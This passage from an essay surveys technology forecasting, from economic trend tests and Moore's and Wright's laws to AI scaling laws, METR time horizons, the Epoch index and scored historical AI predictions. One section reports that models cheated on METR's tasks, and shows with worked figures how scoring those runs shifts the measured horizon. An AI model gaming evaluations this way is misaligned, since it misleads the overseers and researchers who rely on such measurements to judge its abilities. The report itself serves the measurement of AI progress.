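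Economists have been testing for decades whether economic series return to a trend after a shock (are "trend-stationary") or are permanently shifted by it. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser examined fourteen long American series, including output, wages and prices. They could not reject permanent shocks for any except unemployment, which tends to return to a level. In 1989 Pierre Perron found that most of the series looked trend-stationary if he allowed for a single break, usually the crash of 1929. This gives Kurzweil only limited support, because it treats the start of the Depression as a lasting shift in the trend, and he had said that the Depression left no mark. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that Perron had chosen his breaks after seeing the data. When they allowed for this, the evidence for trend-stationarity weakened.

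In 2008 Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena reported that, across 190 countries, output lost in financial crises mostly stayed lost, while countries regained about half of the initial loss after civil wars. American output regained its earlier path after the Depression, with the help of war production, and within a few years of the 2020 pandemic, but not after the 2008 financial crisis. So economies sometimes return to their earlier path after a shock, but not reliably enough for a forecaster to count on it.

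Statistical tests can't settle whether a series returns to its trend after a shock, because a slow return looks much like no return. An economy that closes 5 per cent of the gap between its output and the trend each year still has more than a third of the gap left after twenty years. Most technology series cover less than twenty years, and Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk, in which shocks are permanent, mainly because it forecast better.

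Solar power is one example that favors fixed trend lines over a random walk. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used fixed trend lines. Its solar data ended in 2009, when expensive materials had pushed costs above the line, so its forecast began with a sharp drop. A random walk would have treated the whole increase as permanent. Panel prices did fall steeply over the next few years.

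### Time or experience

Forecasts based on a generalised form of Moore's law predict a technology's cost from the date. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on experience, falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of making a fixed design. Forecasters now apply his law to technologies whose designs keep changing.

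If a technology's cost depends only on time, a forecast is a fixed schedule that nobody can speed up or delay. If cost depends on production, people can speed up progress by buying more of the technology or slow it by buying less.

Nagy and colleagues tested several such laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came a close second. A law that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it. The forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so accuracy depends more on the technology than on which of these laws we use.

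The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. If production grows by a steady percentage, each doubling takes the same number of years, so a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by a fixed percentage each year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found another near tie across 51 technologies. They showed that cumulative production grows at a nearly steady rate because a running total smooths out good and bad years. Their Wright forecasts were only slightly more accurate, even though they used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

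Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing at its usual rate. According to Lafond and colleagues' figures, solar panels became about 23 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which grew by about 37 per cent a year. If that continued for twenty years, both laws would predict that the cost would fall to about one-eleventh of its starting level. If the growth rate of production halved, Moore's law would still predict one-eleventh, but Wright's would predict a little under a third.

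Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law has a built-in ceiling, unlike the S-curves listed beside them in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods. But growth in production will have to slow at some point. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer's *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at present rates. For 2050, they predict that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by Moore's law and $12 to $15 by Wright's law. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

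Ordinary data can't easily show whether making more of a product lowers its cost, because a lower cost also leads people to buy more. Wartime data provide a better test, since governments at war order ships and aircraft for reasons that have little to do with price. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War which found that extra demand did lower prices, but that a simple time trend predicted prices about equally well. Laws that work for products also may not work for whole economies. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same set of laws to 66 developing and emerging economies, and the estimated pace of progress depended heavily on which law was used.

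### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that this number had been doubling every year, and he expected the doubling to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. People now use the name for memory chips as well as processors, as *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* does.

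Chip makers turned this observation into a plan. From the 1990s they published shared roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require, up to fifteen years ahead, so that suppliers of lenses, chemicals and design software could be ready at the same time. A company that fell behind had good reason to spend more until it caught up. Progress was therefore pulled back towards the trend of Moore's law, an effect that Farmer and Lafond's random walk does not include.

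Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the doubling of computer chip density took eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Anyone who extrapolated the curve was also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that companies would keep increasing their research budgets.

Part of the trend ended anyway in about 2005, when clock speeds almost stopped rising. Until then, shrinking transistors had made chips faster without making them hotter, but engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough without letting current leak. The fastest personal computers ran at about 1 gigahertz in 2000. Doubling every two years would have taken them to about 1,000 gigahertz by 2020, but they reached only about 5. Extrapolating the number of transistors on a chip would have produced a far better forecast, although Intel said in 2015 that its doubling time had lengthened to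 about two and a half years. The chip industry published its last joint international roadmap in 2016.

Computing kept improving because engineers found substitutes when older methods reached their limits. They put several processors on one chip and moved heavy calculations to graphics chips, which do thousands of simple operations at once. When flat transistors leaked too much current, they built transistors with raised fins. Flash memory makers stacked cells in layers when the cells became too hard to shrink, and processor makers began joining several small chips in one package. Someone in 2000 could have predicted much of the improvement in computing without predicting these methods. However, software that could not divide its work among many processors missed out on much of that improvement.

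### Solar forecasts that lagged the trend

Official forecasts of solar power were too cautious for years. The International Energy Agency's main scenarios repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, while actual installations kept growing. In 2014 even the agency's high-renewables scenario had solar panels supplying 16 per cent of the world's electricity by 2050. At its recent pace, solar will pass that share in the early 2030s.

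Extending the trend in solar's growth, however, would have been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond calculated in 2015 that solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027 if past growth continued. On that path, its share would have been about 8 per cent in 2024, but it was roughly 3 per cent. Farmer and Lafond offered the 2027 figure only as a comparison and warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does.

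Their cost forecast did better. Solar panels cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and a continued fall of about 10 per cent a year implied about 30 cents in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a 2023 cost of 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or roughly 23 cents in the forecast's 2013 dollars. That is close for a forecast made ten years ahead, but the test was not demanding. The method's error formula gives a 95 per cent range of about 7 cents to $1.26, which would have included the 2023 price even if it had not changed since 2013.

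Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models that combine energy, economics and climate. Around 85 per cent of the scenarios had higher solar costs than the pair's median forecast, and several had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has already built. Most of the gap in costs disappeared once the pair corrected the scenarios' starting prices. The modellers' main mistake was using old data, since they had assumed a similar pace of improvement.

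The same work shows how the fall in a total cost can slow even when each part of the cost follows a steady trend. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year since 1980, but the average cost of everything else in building a wind farm has not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suspect that the difficulty of installing bigger turbines has cancelled out the savings from installers' experience. If turbines start at half the cost of a wind farm, the total at first falls by 2 per cent a year. After twenty years, turbines make up less than a third of the cost, and the total falls by only 1.2 per cent a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 a megawatt-hour, a floor that a single curve fitted to the total would miss.

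### The technologies that dropped out

Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies because the data did not clearly show them improving. These included crude oil, maize, sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14 per cent a year in their data. Removing them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide, so someone forecasting in 1970 would not have known which to leave out. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were about a third of the actual cost.

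The remaining series had also passed an earlier selection. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, which rules out any product that failed quickly. Magnetic bubble memory, which some engineers in the 1970s expected to replace disks, is not in these data sets. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish such a study when the data show a curve. Lafond and colleagues admit that their sample probably has a strong bias.

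Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew in the same way. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few technologies, but this test can't detect a bias that all of them share. Because of that possible bias, the error formula is most reliable for a technology that is already established and improving. Its ranges are probably too narrow and too optimistic for one that people have picked as promising.

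The records also begin only when a product has a price, so we can use them to estimate how quickly a working machine will become cheaper, but not how long researchers will need to get the first one to work.

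## What measured AI trends do and do not predict

AI developers can measure how well their present systems perform and extrapolate to future ones. One such measure follows a formula so closely that OpenAI forecast its value for GPT-4 near the start of training.

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If it gives the right word a probability of one in eight, its loss on that word is 3 bits, because 8 is 2³. The average loss falls as developers spend more computation on training:

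L = L∞ + aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation because nobody can predict a text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. The constant b determines how fast it shrinks, and a sets its scale.

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left out L∞ and estimated b at about 0.054. On that estimate, doubling the computation cuts the loss by 3.7 per cent, and halving the loss takes about 375,000 times as much computation. The researchers noticed that two of their formulas would contradict each other for models far larger than any they had studied. They expected their predictions to fail before models reached that size, but a small change in the exponents would change that size greatly.

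For GPT-4, OpenAI did include a floor. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models by the same method, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and extended the curve through their losses to predict GPT-4's. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results. The forecast was very accurate when tested on OpenAI's own computer code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

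That is a much longer extrapolation than anyone attempted for solar panels, but the prediction was easier because OpenAI kept the method the same, changed only the scale, and controlled both. The formula also contains no date. It predicts what will happen if somebody pays for the computation, much as Lorenz asked what the climate would do if carbon dioxide doubled. The early formulas didn't show the best way to use that computation. The 2020 estimates implied that a developer with 1,000 times as much computation should train a model about 135 times as large. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the model should be only about 32 times as large and should be trained on much more text.

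The floor matters more the further we extrapolate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) refits GPT-4's curve and finds that b is 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with a floor of 0.92 bits a word. Suppose a model's loss is now 1.3 bits. With 10,000 times as much computation, the loss would fall to about 1.05 bits on the curve with a floor and to 0.70 on the curve without one. GPT-4's data clearly favour the floor. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a similar formula to models that classify sprays of particles, but those data are consistent with any floor from zero to 0.2.

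### From loss to abilities

A smooth fall in loss doesn't reliably predict whether a model can write a working program or do a sum, which matters more to most people than the loss itself. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success rate on a selection of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But forecasting from smaller models would have failed on a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise when a good bet lost or a bad one won by luck. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

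In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, the smaller models in the GPT-3 family could barely do three-digit addition, but performance improved sharply above a certain model size.

A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate rises to 11 per cent at 80 per cent accuracy per digit, 35 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy, and 90 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On one large collection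 of tests, over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

This explains many jumps after they have happened, but it doesn't make them easy to forecast. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit. To predict when a model will get whole sums right, we need to know the trend in its accuracy per digit and the number of digits. For a task such as designing an experiment, we need to know how many steps can go wrong and how often the model recovers from a mistake.

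Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend partly on how a model divides its probability among the wrong answers, as Schaeffer and others described in 2024. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent will choose it if the three wrong answers get 25, 25 and 20 per cent, but not if they get 40, 20 and 10.

More recent work forecasts success directly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies the scaling formula to the negative logarithm of the success rate. If the formula has a floor of 0.2, for example, the success rate can't exceed 82 per cent. When one correct attempt was enough to count as success, the floor shrank as the model got more attempts at each problem, and it practically disappeared at about a hundred. How much a user gains from these extra attempts depends on whether they can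 check the answers. A programmer with an automatic test can pick the attempt that works, but someone who can't check the answers gets little benefit.

OpenAI has nevertheless returned to loss as a public measure. *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, reports that the company published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress. Perplexity is loss in another form. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity should change more smoothly over time than test scores, but someone still has to work out which abilities come with each value. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that the relation between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on another depends on its training data, so even converting one loss to the other may work differently for different companies' models.

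### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities by how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in programming. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

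A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes that takes a person 16 hours, but it can't necessarily do everything a person does in two working days. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account under the same title, warned that the best models of the time couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

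In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about 4 hours for the same model at 80 per cent success. If we take the 16 hours at face value, these two figures imply a simple rule for that model:

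odds of success = 16 hours / length of task

The model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours. It still fails about once in seventeen attempts on one-hour tasks, and it succeeds about 9 per cent of the time on tasks that take 160 hours, about a month of work.

The same rule shows how quickly a model might master a particular kind of task. Going from 5 to 95 per cent success multiplies the odds by 361, which takes about eight and a half doublings of the horizon, or almost three years if each doubling takes four months. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's work as evidence for rapid change of this sort, from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a few years, and presents research against it. The length of the change depends on the slope of the curve as well as the doubling time, but headlines usually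 give only the doubling time.

### Seven doublings

In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the time horizon, all from one table of models: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are about four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The horizon would have to double seven times to grow from 16 hours to a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 4 hours, the figure for 80 per cent success, it would have to double nine times.

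| Doubling time | Time to a working year at 50% success | Time to a working year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 4 months (later readings) | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.8 years | 4.8 years |

Counting from spring 2026, the dates run from about the end of 2027 to early 2031. They differ because of the starting year chosen for the trend and how reliable we want the machine to be. All of them assume that the horizon will keep growing exponentially.

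The trend since 2019 rests on more data than the trend since 2024, but much of that data comes from models that worked quite differently. The later trend describes current methods, but it is short, and the rate is the main source of uncertainty in forecasts from short records. Part of the recent speed may be temporary. Developers have been moving a growing share of their computation into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and that share can't exceed 100 per cent. But if AI is already helping to build its successors, even 89 days could prove too long.

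### How good the measurements are

METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure AI progress. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that people had needed eight hours or less for most of the original tasks. The January version of the test has 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. A horizon of 16 hours therefore depends on a few tasks whose length is partly guesswork.

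A model's measured time horizon also changes when METR changes the test. AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, while the January table gives 5 hours and 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Revisions of this size hardly change predicted dates, because 20 per cent is only a third of a doubling, or about a month on the fastest trend.

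*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), written in November 2026 by a member of the LessWrong forum, examines how much uncertainty in the times people take to complete tasks matters. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

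A constant doubling time need not mean constant progress, either. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, so some of the growth that followed was easier than it looked. Among tasks that take hundreds of hours, difficulty may again rise slowly with length, or it may rise sharply, and five timed tasks are too few to tell.

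Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and it didn't consider the figures robust. Suppose a model attempts a hundred 16-hour tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds half the time and its horizon is 16 hours. If we leave out the runs with cheating, the odds of success are 50 to 30, and by the rule for Mythos Preview the horizon is about 27 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is about 37 hours.

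METR published a new set of tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that call for judgment. In one judgment task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can automatically reward a model for writing a program that runs, but rewarding it for choosing a good research question is much harder, so progress in programming may not carry over to choosing research questions.

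### A steady index and sudden jumps

Another way to follow progress is to combine many tests into a single scale, as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, collects data on AI. It calculated that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out. Other models have gained only 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

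Scores on single tests can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent in early September. The index would have gained six or seven points over those months at its usual rate.

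These two patterns are compatible, because the index assumes that scores on each test follow an S-curve. It gives each model an ability, A, and each test a difficulty, D, and the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where s says how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose that on some test each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, and that ability rises by exactly seven points every six months. Starting from 0.3 per cent, the score goes to 5 per cent, then 47, then 94. Ability has risen at a perfectly steady rate, but people who watch this one test see nothing, then a jump, then a ceiling. On ARC-AGI-3 the odds rose more than 300-fold between March and September, which is faster than in this example.

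To forecast such a jump, we need to know the test's difficulty, which we can't estimate well while every model scores near zero. New tests tend to begin at this flat bottom of the curve because their designers want tests that current models fail.

Details of the test set-up can change a model's score as much as months of progress. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that pass information to a model and carry out its moves. The 63 per cent came from the standard harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. A forecast that some model would pass 90 per cent by the end of the year might be right or wrong depending on which harness the forecaster meant.

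The index is easier to predict than a single test, much as the pressure of Kurzweil's gas is predictable although the motion of each molecule is not. A forecast of the index also doesn't show which company will lead, or in which skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable leads in software engineering by 167 to 164.

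However, one new training method can raise many of the index's test scores at once, as seems to have happened with reasoning models, so the tests are not independent in the way molecules are. If the index had existed in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, someone extending the old rate of 8 points a year would have predicted about 148 for September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a year early, and Astra reached 166. Scores rose, as expected from the trend, but at almost twice the old rate.

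Most of the evidence also comes from the same few fields. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all of them in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the finding might not apply to other fields.

### What a point is worth

An index point has no natural meaning because the scale is set by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models and tests. On an earlier version of the scale, Epoch put the annual improvement at about 0.6 units.

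It is hard to say whether AI progress is exponential. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that such a claim needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and that no such scale exists for AI. A model with a higher score is probably better, but we can't say how much better.

For example, Naam reports that among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, five points take 130 days, which is close to the four-month doubling time in later readings of METR's data. So a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential on METR's may describe the same progress. People can cite the first chart to say that AI is improving steadily and the second to say that it is exploding, but neither chart measures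 how valuable the improvement is.

How well models do real work has to be tested directly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

### From a score to an event

Extending a curve gives a future score, but predicting an event, such as machines taking over AI research, also requires knowing what score the event needs and whether the test measures the right thing. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that people have used METR's chart to argue that human-level AI and catastrophe are near, although the chart measures neither how many jobs AI can replace nor how likely a takeover is. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the best known,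 called the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, but the best available benchmark can still be weak evidence about an event.

Naam compared the chart with data from inside two AI companies. He reports that models complete 80 per cent of real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as much shorter inside a company.

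If real work lagged behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, forecasters could correct for it by adding about twenty months, the time needed for five doublings at four months each. But Naam claims that the gap is widening, because the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, adding a fixed delay is not enough. However, June to October is a short period, and researchers may give harder and vaguer tasks to better models, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved.

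The most direct evidence about automated research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks there and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Their main figure, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

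People disagree about which trend fits these scores. A forum user, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support a jump with no other change, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. The choice matters because a steeper slope adds extra points every year, not just once as a jump does. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, scores would rise over the next two years by about 30 points at that rate, 50 at dprkay's and 58 at METR's.

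The cause of the acceleration matters at least as much as its size. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If that is right, AI may be speeding up its own improvement, like Good's machine that designs a better machine. METR was confident that Anthropic's training computation had not begun to grow faster. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress will slow when growth in spending slows.

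METR itself warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about twelve times as productive.

Outsiders can't settle these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by its findings, said the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

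Experiments can measure some of AI's effect on research speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares two models released a few months apart, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The study was also a small trial of the method, on one task with a measurable result.

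Even a reliable figure for one task doesn't give the speed-up for research as a whole. If tasks like this took up half of a researcher's time and everything else stayed the same, a 1.8-fold speed-up on them would make the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and left people to choose the questions and judge the results, research would go five times as fast, still limited by how quickly those people worked.

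## How past long-range forecasts turned out

Today's extrapolations from AI test scores can't be checked for years, but people have been predicting when machines will think since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed.

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1985 they couldn't. These forecasts are easy to score because each includes a specific event and a deadline.

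Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century did not come true, but this is only weak evidence against his judgment. He called it more likely than not, which means only a probability above 50 per cent, and someone who says 55 per cent expects to be wrong nearly half the time. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is still open. If he meant, for example, a 90 per cent chance spread evenly over those 26 years, and no singularity occurs by the end of 2026, he will have put about 76 of the 90 percentage points on years without one.

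In 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that his T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", but that this was a target, not a prediction. He guessed the same range as Vinge, though he added that he wouldn't be surprised if the singularity happened the next day. It would be unfair to count 2005 as a failed forecast, although setting it as a target suggests he thought it was possible.

### The twenty-year cluster

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in the dates people had predicted for human-level AI. They separated dated forecasts from conditional ones (if human-level AI is cheap to copy, it will cause mass unemployment), from plans (such as scanning a brain and simulating it) and from arguments about whether AI is possible at all. Of the 257 predictions they collected, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

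Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Failed forecasts were similar to those still open, and experts' dates were similar to everybody else's. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the forecasters had little idea when AI would arrive. They found no support for the popular joke that people expect it just before their own death.

In 2015 AI Impacts found a mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts. Their spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently used one that recorded how each person reached the forecast. They agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by profession, the groups did differ, and people trying to build general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. It also found that median dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those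 from statements people volunteered in public. Someone who expects AI in eighty years has little reason to write about it, so some of the clustering may reflect who chooses to make a public forecast.

Competent forecasters can also produce a predicted date that keeps receding. Suppose the chance of success is 3.4 per cent every year, regardless of earlier failures. The median wait is then always twenty years, so a perfectly informed forecaster would have said "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000. The chance of no success between 1960 and 2020 would be one in eight.

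People who extend a curve to a threshold can't use that excuse, because if the curve is right, the predicted date should stay the same. Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045, though he has postponed some others.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which predicted that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer, and Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged experts to be generally overconfident and found explicit models more reliable than expert judgement.

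### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is the easiest singularity forecaster to check, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Several people have scored the 2009 list, and Kurzweil has scored it twice himself.

| Who graded | Year predicted | Number of statements | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
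| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 2009 | 171 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls scoring Kurzweil's predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise". In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil rated 115 of his own predictions entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Armstrong organised volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and published their verdicts in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). About one verdict in eight was "cannot decide".

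Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's own score and the volunteers'. Kurzweil called twelve predictions essentially correct because he expected them to come true within a few years, arguing that he had been writing about decades. Without those twelve, he would still have scored 78 per cent. The volunteers also allowed for lateness, since Armstrong let them count anything that had come true by 2011.

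Most of the disagreement is about what the words mean. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also marked correct his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, because he counted cameras and music players as computers. These interpretations are possible, but few readers in 1999 would have understood the predictions that way.

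Armstrong's instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil*, a companion post with the same main title, ruled out such readings. He told volunteers to give an ambiguous statement no benefit of the doubt and to ask whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, but not to mark a statement down for being trivial. Two groups with nearly the same instructions still reached results twelve percentage points apart, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on the judges.

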